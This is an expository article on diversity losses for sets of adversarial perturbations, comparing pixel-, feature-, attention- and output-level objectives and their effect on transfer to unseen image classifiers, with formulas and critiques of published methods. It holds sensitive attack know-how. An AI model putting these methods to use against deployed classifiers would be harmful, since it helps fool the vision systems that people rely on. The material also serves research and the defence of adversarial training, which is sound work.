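# Diversity losses for adversarial perturbations: pixel-level and feature-level objectives and their effect on transfer to unseen models

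## Adversarial perturbations, transfer and what "diversity" refers to

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. The altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person. Most methods produce one perturbation at a time. Some produce a set, and some of those add a diversity loss, a training term that improves as the perturbations in the set become less alike. Researchers have measured this diversity in the pixels of the perturbations and in the features a network computes from them. The open question is whether either kind of diversity makes the perturbations work better against classifiers the attacker had no access to.

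### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A neural network passes that list through a sequence of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers called activations, or features. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger parts of objects. The final layer (the softmax) outputs one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

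An image x has the correct class y, and a classifier predicts the label f(x). The attacker wants a small perturbation δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, f(x + δ) must be one particular wrong label.

"Small" means that δ stays within a perturbation budget ε, usually a cap on how much any pixel value can change, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, sets the cap at 16 on the 0–255 scale. Studies of universal perturbations more often use 10. A larger budget makes every attack easier, so success rates at different budgets are not comparable.

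To find δ, an attacker usually follows a gradient. The classification loss L is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability, and its gradient with respect to the image gives, for every pixel value, the direction that raises L. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size in that direction:

δ = ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes many small steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips the result back into the budget whenever it strays outside:

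x₍t+1₎ = Clip(x₍t₎ + α · sign(∇L(x₍t₎, y)))

### Surrogates, targets and transfer

Computing that gradient requires the network's weights. An attacker who lacks the weights of the classifier they want to fool (the target model) can compute the perturbation on another network (the surrogate model) and then try it on the target. A target is unseen if it played no part in making the perturbation. Transferability is how often perturbations made on a surrogate also fool unseen targets. Terms vary between papers. Wang and colleagues call the target the "victim model", while some work on generators uses "target" for the network that supplies the gradients, which is the surrogate here.

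The success rate is the share of test images on which the attack changes the classifier's answer as intended. Wang and colleagues count an image when the predicted label differs from the correct one. Other papers report a fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes at all. The two rates can differ on images that the classifier already gets wrong, but they are equal if the test set contains only images it gets right. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built such a set for *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, using 5,000 images that every network in their experiment classified correctly.

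Transfer is often poor. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM images crafted on a surrogate ResNet-50 fool that model 99.6% of the time. The same images fool Inception-v3, another convolutional network, 17.7% of the time and ViT, a vision transformer, 7.5% of the time. One-step FGSM has a success rate of only 49.2% on the surrogate, but it transfers better than I-FGSM to every other model in the comparison, with 32.8% on Inception-v3 and 11.9% on ViT.

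Optimising a perturbation further against the surrogate can therefore make it less effective on other models. Xie and colleagues describe this as overfitting, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data. In their account, the iterative attack settles into a poor local maximum of the loss that depends on the surrogate's particular weights. The numbers fit this explanation but don't prove it. Much of the hope that diversity will improve transfer is based on it.

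### From one perturbation to a generator of many

The attacks above compute a separate perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one fixed pattern can fool a classifier on most natural images. The algorithm goes through a collection of training images one by one, skipping any on which the current pattern v already fools the classifier. For each of the others, it computes the smallest additional change that moves the perturbed image across the classifier's decision boundary, adds that change to v, and projects v back into the budget. It repeats this process until v fools a chosen share of the collection.

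A pattern computed on the network VGG-F, limited to a change of 10 per pixel value, altered that network's label for 93.7% of 50,000 validation images not used to compute it. The same pattern altered 48.4% of labels on GoogLeNet and 42.1% on VGG-19. A pattern computed on VGG-19 transferred better, altering at least 53% of labels on each of the other five networks. The choice of surrogate network alone can therefore affect transfer substantially, even without a diversity term.

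Each run of this algorithm returns one perturbation, and reshuffling the training images gives another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took five such patterns for GoogLeNet as evidence of diversity because the normalised inner product between any two, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, never exceeded 0.1. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, concluded instead that repeated runs of the same algorithm end up with very similar perturbations. The two papers seem to disagree mostly about how to measure similarity. Two copies of a fine texture, one shifted by a few pixels, can have an inner product near zero and still look alike, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues themselves note that their five patterns look similar.

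Another way to produce a set of perturbations is to train a generator, a second network G that turns a random vector z, the latent code, into a perturbation G(z). In the design by Mopuri and colleagues, z holds ten random numbers between −1 and 1, and the last layer of G scales its output so that no pixel value can exceed the budget of 10. Training keeps the surrogate's weights fixed and adjusts only G, so that its perturbations lower the surrogate's confidence in the labels it gave to the clean images. After training, producing a new perturbation takes one random draw of z and one pass through G, without computing gradients.

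In principle, different latent codes give different perturbations. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues report in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* that changing their generator's input pattern produces a diverse set of universal perturbations. But their loss contains only a fooling term, which does not reward variety. A generator that maps every code to the same strong perturbation scores just as well as one that maps them to many equally strong ones. Researchers call it mode collapse when a generator produces nearly the same output whatever the latent code.

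Mopuri and colleagues added their diversity term because they feared that a generator trained only to fool the classifier would learn a limited set of effective perturbations. A later survey, also titled *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), similarly describes the term as keeping the perturbations from all converging on one. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017), an early work on generators that take the image itself as input rather than a latent code, gives this worry some basis. One of its trained networks added roughly the same perturbation, a pattern resembling part of a soccer ball, to every image. The perturbation was nearly independent of the image, just as a latent-code generator's output could become nearly independent of the code.

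### Why researchers want a varied set

One reason to seek diverse perturbations is to map a model's weaknesses. A single working perturbation proves little more than that a classifier is vulnerable. Mopuri and colleagues argue that knowing the whole range of perturbations that fool a network would better show where it fails. It would also help with adversarial training, a defence that trains the classifier on perturbed images with their correct labels. A classifier trained on only one pattern of perturbation may learn to resist only that pattern. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* likewise suggests that more varied examples might improve such training.

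Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already fine-tuned VGG-F on images carrying perturbations drawn at random from a pool of ten, then computed a new universal perturbation against the fine-tuned network. Its fooling rate was 76.2%, down from 93.7%, so the network improved but remained very vulnerable. The drop alone does not show how much of the improvement came from using ten patterns rather than from training on perturbed images at all.

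The other reason for using a diversity loss is the hypothesis that it improves transfer. Many perturbations can fool a surrogate. Some exploit quirks of its own weights, and others exploit patterns that many classifiers rely on. An optimiser with no other objective will find whatever fools the surrogate most easily, even if it relies on those quirks. A diversity loss pushes the set of perturbations away from that one easy solution, which would make it more likely that some or most of them exploit weaknesses that other networks share.

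Mopuri and colleagues introduced their diversity term to cover the space of perturbations, and reported good transfer as a property of the finished generator. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) gives the same term the stronger purpose of raising the fooling rate and the transfer between models, which needs its own evidence. A diversity loss does not specifically reward perturbations that exploit weaknesses shared across models, so a set can be very varied while every member exploits a different quirk of the surrogate. The term could even drive the generator towards perturbations that are unusual because they are weak.

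"Transfers better" is also ambiguous for a set of perturbations. It can refer to mean success, which is the average success rate of the members, or to any-of-k success, which is the share of images on which at least one of k members fools the model. Suppose two perturbations each fool the model on half the test images. Any-of-2 success is 50% if they succeed on the same half and 100% if they succeed on opposite halves, but mean success is 50% in both cases. Making the members succeed on different images therefore raises any-of-k success almost by definition, as long as the individual members don't get weaker. It is harder to determine whether a diversity loss raises mean success on unseen targets, which matters more to an attacker who gets only one try.

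### Four uses of the word

The literature on transfer uses "diversity" in at least four senses, three of which are unrelated to how the members of a set differ.

Input diversity is the best-known sense of the term. Xie and colleagues modify I-FGSM so that, at each step and with probability 0.5, the attack enlarges the image by a random amount, pads it with zeros at random positions, and takes the gradient through this altered copy. The idea comes from data augmentation, which randomly changes training images to prevent overfitting. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, success on the unseen Inception-v4 rose from 14.8% to 35.5%, while success on the surrogate stayed at 99.9%. People sometimes have this effect in mind when they say that diversity helps transfer. But the attack still produces one perturbation per image, and the diversity is in the versions of the image used to compute it.

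Diversity can also refer to the surrogate models. An attacker can compute one perturbation against several networks at once, in the hope that a perturbation that fools all of them will also fool unseen networks. Wang and colleagues report 14.5% on ViT for a momentum version of I-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, and 32.2% for a basic ensemble attack on four convolutional networks. Using several surrogates also works for generators. Mopuri and colleagues trained a generator against four networks and tested it on three others, where its mean fooling rate was 76.4%. Their best generator with a single surrogate, VGG-16, reached 71.3% on the same three, probably helped by the inclusion of the closely related VGG-19. Both generators were trained with a diversity loss, so the gain is better attributed to the extra surrogates than to that loss.

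"Diversity" can also refer to differences among the features within a single image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and carries a separate feature vector, or token, for each patch through its layers. In *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measure how far the tokens in a layer lie from their average, and compute one perturbation per image that shrinks this distance in the middle layers until the tokens are nearly alike. Despite its name, the attack reduces diversity, and its loss is not a set-diversity loss because it never compares two perturbations.

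The last sense of diversity is set diversity, which is how much the perturbations in a set differ from one another under a stated measure. For universal perturbations, the set is a few patterns applied to every image, while for image-specific perturbations, each image has its own set. The Attentive-Diversity Attack aims for set diversity by training a generator with a loss that separates the attention maps produced by different latent codes.

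The measure has to be stated because the difference between two perturbations δ₁ and δ₂ depends on where one looks:

- Pixel-level diversity compares δ₁ and δ₂ directly, or the images x + δ₁ and x + δ₂, as arrays of numbers.
- Feature-level diversity compares the activations that the two perturbed images produce at some layer of a network.
- Attention-level diversity compares those activations after weighting them by their importance for the true class.
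- Output-level diversity compares the predicted class probabilities or labels.

These measures can disagree. The shifted texture scores as very different in pixels, yet it may produce much the same activations deep in a network, because later layers respond more to the kind of pattern than to its exact position. Conversely, two perturbations that differ in few pixels can push the same image towards different classes. A loss that rewards difference at one level therefore does little to guarantee difference at the others.

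## Diversity losses computed on pixels

The simplest way to make two perturbations differ is to subtract one from the other and reward a large difference. Attacks use a version of this loss from image generation, where mode collapse was already a familiar problem.

### The ratio loss

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked with generators that take an input x, such as a line drawing, together with a latent code z, and output a realistic image G(x, z) that fits the input. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these images from real ones, and the generator learns to get past it. Many images can fit one drawing, so different codes should give different images. In practice, the generators often ignored the code. Yang and colleagues therefore gave the generator an extra term to maximise:

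L_z = average over z₁, z₂ of min( ‖G(x, z₁) − G(x, z₂)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖, τ )

The diversity term is the distance between two outputs for the same input, divided by the distance between their codes. A collapsed generator produces nearly identical outputs for every pair of codes, so the term is near zero. A weight λ sets how much the term counts relative to realism.

The codes are drawn at random and training cannot change them, so the denominator is fixed for any one pair and only gives pairs of similar codes more weight. Dividing by it also makes the comparison between pairs fairer, since similar codes can reasonably give similar images. *Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis* (2019) uses nearly the same ratio and supports it with an empirical finding that, in a collapsed generator, the distance between two images shrinks disproportionately as their codes move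 closer together. The ratio detects this local collapse, which a plain average of distances could miss.

The weights don't vary much. For codes of eight standard normal numbers, a length that Yang and colleagues used, the Euclidean distance between two codes averages about 3.9, with a standard deviation of about 1.0. The loss therefore mainly rewards average distance between outputs, with a modest correction for how close the codes are.

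The ratio is also related to the generator's slope, meaning how fast its output changes as the code changes. Moving along the straight line γ(t) from z₁ to z₂, the total change in the output is the integral of the slope times the step z₂ − z₁. The norm of an integral cannot exceed the integral of the norm, so dividing by ‖z₂ − z₁‖ gives:

‖G(x, z₂) − G(x, z₁)‖ / ‖z₂ − z₁‖ ≤ ∫₀¹ ‖∇_z G(x, γ(t))‖ dt

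Raising the ratio therefore forces up the average slope along the line. A higher average slope doesn't necessarily raise the ratio, because the output could change a great deal along the line and return to where it started.

Yang and colleagues use the same ratio to explain how collapse spreads. Suppose one training update pulls the output for z₁ closer to some popular image by e. They prove that the update also pulls the outputs for all codes in some neighbourhood of z₁ towards that image by at least e/2. The lower the ratio, the larger this neighbourhood can be, so a generator whose output already changes little between codes can collapse for many codes at once.

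The upper bound τ keeps the loss numerically stable, since two nearly identical codes make the denominator tiny and the ratio huge. It also acts as a target, because once a pair's ratio reaches τ, moving its outputs further apart no longer improves the loss. When the generator's last layer already bounds its output, Yang and colleagues drop τ and control the term through λ alone.

Their experiments show that a loss on pixels can also increase variety in image features, but not reliably. They measured this variety with LPIPS, a distance between the features that a pretrained network computes from two images. On a task that turns label maps into photographs, LPIPS rose from 0.01 without the loss to 0.18 with λ = 8, and the images came closer to the distribution of real ones. With λ = 20, LPIPS rose only to 0.20, and the images became much less realistic. On a task that fills in the missing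 centre of a face, the pixel loss raised LPIPS only from 0.00 to 0.01. The faces differed mostly in skin colour, which is an easy way to change many pixels at once.

### One training step in an attack

Kim, Hong and Yoon (2022), in *Diverse Generative Perturbations on Attention Space for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, brought the ratio into transferable attacks. Their own method, the Attentive-Diversity Attack, applies it to attention maps. In a master's thesis with the same title, Kim (2023) also tried it on the perturbed images themselves, a variant that transferred less well. One training step of the pixel variant goes as follows:

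1. Take an image x with correct class y, and draw two latent codes z₁ and z₂ from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Run the generator g once for each code and add the results to the image within the budget: x₁ = Clip(x + ε · g(x, z₁)), and likewise x₂.
3. Pass both images through the surrogate and compute the attack terms, which reward a wrong answer and a changed attention map.
4. Compute the diversity term ‖x₁ − x₂‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖.
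5. Add the terms, each with its own weight, and adjust the generator to raise the total.

The image x cancels out of x₁ − x₂ except where pixel values are clipped, so comparing the perturbed images amounts to comparing the perturbations. With the Euclidean distance, the gradient of the diversity term with respect to x₁ is (x₁ − x₂) / (‖x₁ − x₂‖ · ‖z₁ − z₂‖). This pushes every pixel value of x₁ away from the corresponding value of x₂. The surrogate doesn't appear in this gradient, so it influences the step only through the attack terms.

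Kim and colleagues leave out τ. This fits Yang and colleagues' rule for bounded outputs, because the perturbation budget is a bound. But without τ, the generator can keep gaining from making two perturbations more different until they reach the budget or the attack terms get worse.

Pixel distance can also increase without adding any variety. *Normalized Diversification* (2019) points out that scaling up a generator's outputs increases the distances between them without fixing mode collapse. In an attack, doubling the change to each pixel value from 5 to 10 doubles the distance between two perturbations, even though their patterns are as alike as before. Both may then fool a model on more images simply because they are stronger.

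### Varied perturbations for defence

Before Kim and colleagues, two groups had produced varied perturbations of a single image for adversarial training. Kim and colleagues describe both methods as limited to pixel-level diversity, which is broadly right, though the two work differently.

In *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) trained a recursive, stochastic generator, which builds up a perturbation over repeated passes and produces different results from different random codes. They reported that classifiers trained on its output resisted a range of attacks better on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The code released with the paper, *l2l da* (2019), has a setting called "dsgan_lambda", after the method of Yang and colleagues, with values from 0.02 to 0.5 depending on the dataset. The name suggests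 the ratio loss but doesn't show whether the distance is between pixels or features. Kim and colleagues' description is good evidence for pixels, since Seunghoon Hong is an author of all three papers. According to the notes to the code, the team chose when to stop training by looking at test performance, which tends to make robustness results look somewhat better than they are.

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, use no distance between pairs. For each training image, they look for a whole probability distribution p over perturbations that maximises

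average of L(f(x + δ), y) over δ drawn from p + λ · H(p)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. Without it, the best p would put all its probability on the single strongest perturbation, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. The entropy term therefore does the same job as a diversity loss.

In the simplest version, each pixel value has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. The method draws a Gaussian number u from these and sets the change to ε · tanh(u), which always stays within the budget. The entropy then has an exact formula with one contribution per pixel value. Apart from constants and a noise term that training cannot affect, each contribution is the average of:

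log σ + log(1 − tanh²(u))

The first part of the entropy grows as the values spread out, and the second falls without limit as the change approaches ±ε. Entropy therefore discourages changes at the edge of the budget, while a distance loss encourages them, so two reasonable measures of variety can conflict even at the pixel level.

A second version has a network predict μ and σ from the image. A third uses a generator with a latent code, which has no exact entropy formula available. Dong and colleagues train another network to recover the code from the perturbation, and reward the generator when recovery succeeds. This maximises a lower bound on the entropy, up to a constant. Earlier work on image generation used a similar recovery network, and Yang and colleagues proposed the ratio loss partly as a simpler alternative. In principle, the network could recover the code even if it affected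 only a few pixels of the perturbation.

Dong and colleagues' objective is pixel-level in the sense that it rewards variety in the perturbation itself and does not compare a classifier's activations. Perturbations drawn from the learned distribution were more varied in pixels, lying 1.95 apart on average, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, against 1.56 for projected gradient descent (PGD, essentially I-FGSM from random starting points). The two attacks were about equally strong against a classifier given ordinary adversarial training, which was 49.97% accurate under the learned perturbations and 50.03% accurate under PGD.

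On CIFAR-10, training on the varied perturbations raised accuracy to 50.56%, from 48.26% with PGD-based training, counting only images that the classifier got right under every attack in the main test. Raising λ generally increased both entropy and robustness, but too large a value reduced robustness. These results do not measure how well the varied perturbations transfer, and Dong and colleagues' transfer tests used standard attacks against the defended classifiers.

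### How far apart unrelated patterns lie

Random perturbations provide a baseline for pixel distances. For an image of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values and a budget of 10, a coin toss sets each value of the perturbation to +10 or −10. Every such perturbation has Euclidean length 10 · √150,528 ≈ 3,880.

Two independent patterns of this kind agree on about half the values and differ by 20 on the rest, so the distance between them is about √(75,264 · 20²) ≈ 5,490. The largest possible distance, between a pattern and its negative, is 20 · √150,528 ≈ 7,760. The cosine (normalised inner product) between two random patterns averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√150,528 ≈ 0.0026. A cosine of 0.1, the limit that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported for their universal perturbations, would be almost 39 standard deviations above that average.

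Unrelated patterns in a space this large are therefore normally close to orthogonal, without any optimisation or knowledge of a classifier. The same holds for smaller images. With the image size and budget of Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, two random patterns at the edge of the budget would be about 2.46 apart, further apart than the perturbations in either set they compared.

For a generator, 5,490 is also the maximum average distance between two independent outputs. The average squared distance is at most twice the largest possible squared length, so the average distance is at most √2 · 3,880 ≈ 5,490. Coin-toss noise already reaches this limit. If we ignore the denominator of the ratio loss, a generator of pure noise would therefore get nearly the highest possible score, and only the attack terms keep training from producing one.

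The choice of norm also matters. Yang and colleagues mostly used the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute differences. With it, a generator that outputs one full-budget pattern for half the codes and its negative for the other half has the same average distance as one that outputs new independent noise for every code. Dividing by the distance between codes gives some protection if the two halves occupy separate regions of the code space, because codes with opposite outputs then tend to be further apart and the ratio gives those pairs less weight.

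### Different pixels, similar effect

Pairs of perturbations can be the same distance apart but related in very different ways. In the table, every pixel value changes by exactly 10, either up or down.

| Pair of perturbations | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The same pattern twice | 1 | 0 |
| Two independent random patterns | about 0 | about 5,490 |
| Stripes four pixels wide, and the same stripes shifted by two pixels | 0 | about 5,490 |
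| Two patterns identical in half the values and opposite in the other half | 0 | about 5,490 |
| A pattern and its negative | −1 | about 7,760 |

Slightly shifting a texture, such as these stripes, may leave a network's deeper activations nearly unchanged, but a pixel loss scores the original and shifted stripes as unrelated.

Flipping a perturbation's sign gives the largest possible distance, but whether the attack still works depends on the perturbation. Flipping the sign of the stripes is the same as shifting them by four pixels, so the effect of a regular texture like this may well survive. If a perturbation instead follows the gradient of one image, a flip reverses its first-order effect and usually helps the classifier, so the attack terms would penalize the flip.

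The pair that is identical in half its values shows the most general problem. If the shared half alone fools the surrogate and the network hardly responds to the rest, the two perturbations attack in the same way even though their cosine is zero.

Images contain a lot of such ignored detail. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 outputs, and each output has one gradient with respect to the image. Together these gradients span at most 1,000 of the image's 150,528 dimensions. A small enough change in any of the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 149,528, leaves every output unchanged to first order. A budget of 10 is not always small enough for this approximation to hold, but with so many dimensions left over, a generator should have plenty of room to vary its output without changing how it attacks. Because varying ignored detail does not worsen the attack terms, it is the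 easiest way for the generator to satisfy a pixel loss.

### The case for measuring pixels

Real generators can't use all of this freedom. Their codes contain only eight or sixteen numbers, and their convolutional layers tend to produce structured patterns, so they can't easily produce independent noise at every pixel. A pixel loss also at least penalises complete collapse, and some pixel difference is necessary for any other kind of difference, because identical images produce identical activations in every network.

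A pixel-level diversity loss also adds little computation, because the perturbed images are already in memory and computing the loss takes only a subtraction and a norm. It does not require choosing a layer or deciding how to weight activations of very different sizes.

The best argument for pixel losses is that they don't depend on the surrogate. If attacks transfer poorly because they overfit to one network, that network's features are a questionable measure of whether two perturbations differ, since a feature loss may reward differences that affect only the surrogate. A pixel loss can't overfit in this way, but it also doesn't account for how any network processes the image.

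How much this helps probably depends on the other terms in the objective. On the label maps, the discriminator rejected unrealistic images, so the generator had to find variety among plausible ones. The attack terms are far more permissive and allow any pattern within the budget that misleads the surrogate, so an attacker is more likely to get superficial variety, like the changes in skin colour. A defender has a better reason to measure diversity in pixels, because the budget limits pixel values and a classifier meant to withstand every perturbation within it benefits from training on as much of that space as possible.

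## Diversity losses computed on features, attention maps and outputs

A pixel loss rewards any difference between two perturbations, even one that barely affects the classifier. An attacker can avoid this by passing both perturbed images through the surrogate and comparing the resulting features, attention maps or outputs. Differences that don't change the network's response are then not rewarded. Published losses make this comparison at different points in the network, not always where their formulas suggest.

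### Shuffled perturbations

NAG, the generator of universal perturbations that Mopuri and colleagues trained, compares perturbations by swapping them between images. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw B images x₁, …, x_B and B latent codes, and run the generator on the codes to get B perturbations δ₁, …, δ_B. The batch size B is 64 for shallower surrogates such as VGG-F and 32 for deeper ones.
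2. Pass the clean images through the surrogate and note the label c that it predicts for each.
3. Add each perturbation to the image with the same number.
4. Shuffle the perturbations so that none keeps its place, and add them to the same images again. Image xₙ now carries some other perturbation, δₙ′.
5. Pass both perturbed batches through the surrogate, compute the loss and adjust the generator.

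The fooling term for one image is

L_f = −log(1 − q′_c)

where q′_c is the probability that the surrogate still gives to the label c after the perturbation. The term is about 2.30 when that probability is 0.9, and about 0.05 when it is 0.05. The diversity term is

L_d = −Σₙ d( fⁱ(xₙ + δₙ), fⁱ(xₙ + δₙ′) )

where fⁱ is the output of layer i and d is a distance. The minus sign is there because training minimises the total, L_f + λL_d. Mopuri and colleagues set λ = 1, reasoning that fooling and diversity matter equally.

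The shuffle moves only the perturbations, so both sides of the comparison use the same image and any difference in the network's response must come from the perturbations. Comparing x₁ + δ₁ with x₂ + δ₂ would also reward the generator for differences between the photographs, which already produce different activations. The shuffle adds only one extra pass through the surrogate per image, and over many training steps it compares different pairs of codes.

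The formula allows any layer, but Mopuri and colleagues implemented it with the softmax layer and the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so in practice the loss was computed on outputs. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* repeats the general formula and describes fⁱ as the feature at layer i, which makes this easy to miss. NAG's results are therefore not evidence about diversity losses computed on intermediate activations.

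Probabilities are never negative, so the cosine distance between two softmax outputs lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when the outputs are identical and 1 when they have no class in common. The generator therefore gains most when two perturbations push the same image into different classes, and how they do so makes no difference. Two perturbations that disrupt quite different features count as identical if both make the network predict "jigsaw puzzle" with the same confidence. (This was among the most frequent wrong labels from the VGG-F generator.)

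The cosine distance also flattens near zero, since it is about θ²/2 for a small angle θ. The diversity term therefore pushes weakest when two outputs are nearly the same, which is when a strong push is most needed to prevent collapse. The slope of the Euclidean distance stays the same however close the two vectors are. NAG still produced visibly varied perturbations, so the weak slope can't have prevented the generator from learning diverse outputs.

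The amount of variety also depended on choices outside the loss, such as the length of the latent code. Mopuri and colleagues got similar fooling rates but less visual variety with codes of 50 and 100 numbers than with codes of ten. Setting λ = 1 does not weight the two terms equally, because their scales differ. The published formulas also sum the diversity term over the batch but give the fooling term for a single image. If the code summed the diversity term and averaged the fooling term, the diversity term's effective weight would be 32 or 64 times larger.

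### Synthetic images and a lighter loss than the formula

Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, adapted the idea for an attacker who has the surrogate's weights but none of its training images. They first synthesise substitute images, called class impressions, by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels to raise the network's score for a chosen class. They stop when the network's confidence in that class reaches a level drawn at random between 55% and 99%, so that some impressions are easier to recognise than others. They use the pre-softmax score because a class's softmax probability can also rise when the other classes' scores fall. Ten impressions for each of 1,000 classes make a training set of 10,000.

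The generator then trains on these impressions with the same fooling term as NAG and the following diversity term:

L_d = −Σ d( fˡ(x + vᵢ), fˡ(x + vⱼ) ), over all i ≠ j in the batch

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are two of the generator's perturbations, x is one class impression, and l is the layer. This loss is also meant to prevent mode collapse, and the two terms again have equal weight.

The formula sums over all pairs of perturbations, but in the implementation Mopuri and colleagues pick one pair for each impression in the batch and compute one distance. With their batch size of 32, the full sum has 992 ordered pairs per impression, and computing it for the whole batch would take 1,024 passes through the surrogate rather than 64, which may be why they simplified it. They report that they "typically" used the softmax layer with the cosine distance, and mention intermediate layers with the Euclidean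 distance only as an option. The loss in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* was therefore also mostly output-level, and differed little in practice from NAG's.

The synthetic images make this method more dependent on the surrogate, which supplies the images as well as the fooling term and the measure of diversity. NAG took its images from an outside source and used the surrogate only to evaluate the perturbations.

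### The attention-level loss

Kim and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores features irrelevant to the classifier's decision. They argue that classifiers with different weights rely on similar parts of an object, so disrupting those parts should fool many of them. Pixel or feature diversity could be high even if the perturbations all change these important features in the same way.

They start from Grad-CAM, a method for showing which parts of an image a classifier relied on. The last convolutional layer of a network outputs a stack of channels F₁, F₂, …, each a small map of where in the image some pattern appears. In Inception-v3 this layer is called Mixed_7c and has 2,048 channels of 8 × 8 positions. For the true class t with score y_t, Grad-CAM gives channel k the weight

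α_k = average over positions of ∂y_t/∂F_k

which is large if the channel strongly supports class t. The weighted channels A′_k = α_k F_k form the attention representation. An ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap would now add the channels together, but Kim and colleagues keep them separate.

Next comes channel normalisation. Without it, they explain, the generator perturbs only the few channels with the largest values, and this limits how varied its perturbations can be. The thesis version gives the formula, which in the present notation is

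A_k = α_k A′_k / ‖α_k A′_k‖

The result goes into the ratio loss in place of the pixels.

The normalisation formula in the thesis of Kim and colleagues has an odd consequence. It leaves open whether the norm covers one channel at a time or all of them together. Their remark that they "normalize each feature channel" suggests one at a time. But then the weights cancel:

α_k² F_k / ‖α_k² F_k‖ = F_k / ‖F_k‖

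A channel that matters a hundred times more than another for the true class has the same influence. The extra α_k in the formula may be a mistake. Without it, the normalisation would keep only the sign of the weight. If the norm instead covers all the channels together, it preserves the weights, but the largest channels still dominate, which the normalisation was supposed to prevent.

On the channel-by-channel reading, the attention-level loss is a feature-level loss with equalised channels. Kim and colleagues found that it transferred better than their feature-level variant, but on this reading the advantage might come from equalising the channels and have little to do with importance.

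Even without normalisation, the attention and feature representations are closely related. After Mixed_7c, Inception-v3 only averages each channel over its 64 positions and applies one linear layer. If y_t is the score before the softmax, as is usual for Grad-CAM, then α_k is the linear layer's weight from channel k to class t, divided by 64, so it is the same for every image of that class. The attention representation is then the feature representation with each channel k multiplied by the constant α_k.

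The full objective, which the generator maximises, is

L = L_cls + 10 · L_attn + 1000 · L_div

L_cls is the classification loss, L_attn is the distance between the attention representations of the perturbed and the clean image, and L_div is the ratio loss. The effective weight of L_div is smaller than 1,000 because the ratio divides by the distance between two codes of 16 normally distributed numbers, which averages about 5.6. One unit of distance between two perturbed images therefore adds roughly 180 to the objective, while one unit of distance from the clean image adds 10.

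That is still a large weight, and the diversity term does more than reward variety. By the triangle inequality, two attention representations A₁ and A₂ can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the clean one, A₀:

‖A₁ − A₂‖ ≤ ‖A₁ − A₀‖ + ‖A₂ − A₀‖

If the two perturbed representations lie 10 apart, at least one must lie 5 or more from the clean representation. So the diversity term also rewards disrupting the image's features, which is the purpose of L_attn. When adding the term improves transfer, some of the gain may come from stronger disruption rather than from variety.

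### How feature distance relates to pixel distance

A short derivation connects these losses to the pixel loss. It rests on an approximation that Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, used to find universal perturbations that change a hidden layer as much as possible. For a small perturbation δ, a layer f responds almost linearly:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J δ

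J is the Jacobian, a table with one row per activation and one column per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which that activation changes with that pixel value, starting from the clean image x. Writing this for two perturbations δ₁ and δ₂ and subtracting removes f(x), which leaves

‖f(x + δ₁) − f(x + δ₂)‖ ≈ ‖J(δ₁ − δ₂)‖

If J is the identity matrix, each activation copies one pixel value and the formula gives the pixel distance. Any other J stretches some differences and shrinks others before the formula measures them.

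For an image with two pixel values and a network with Jacobian J = diag(10, 0.1), the first activation changes ten times as fast as the first pixel value, and the second activation changes a tenth as fast as the second pixel value.

| Difference δ₁ − δ₂ | Pixel distance | J(δ₁ − δ₂) | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | (2, 0) | 2 |

The two perturbations in the top row are five times as far apart as the other pair in pixel space, but only one-twentieth as far apart in feature space. A pixel loss and a feature loss would therefore rank the two pairs' diversity in opposite order.

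The two losses would also push the generator in different directions. The gradient of the squared pixel distance with respect to δ₁ is 2(δ₁ − δ₂), and that of the squared feature distance is about 2JᵀJ(δ₁ − δ₂). In the example, JᵀJ = diag(100, 0.01), so if two perturbations differ by the same amount in both pixels, the feature loss pushes them apart 10,000 times as hard in the first pixel as in the second. An attack can get this gradient by backpropagation, without computing J.

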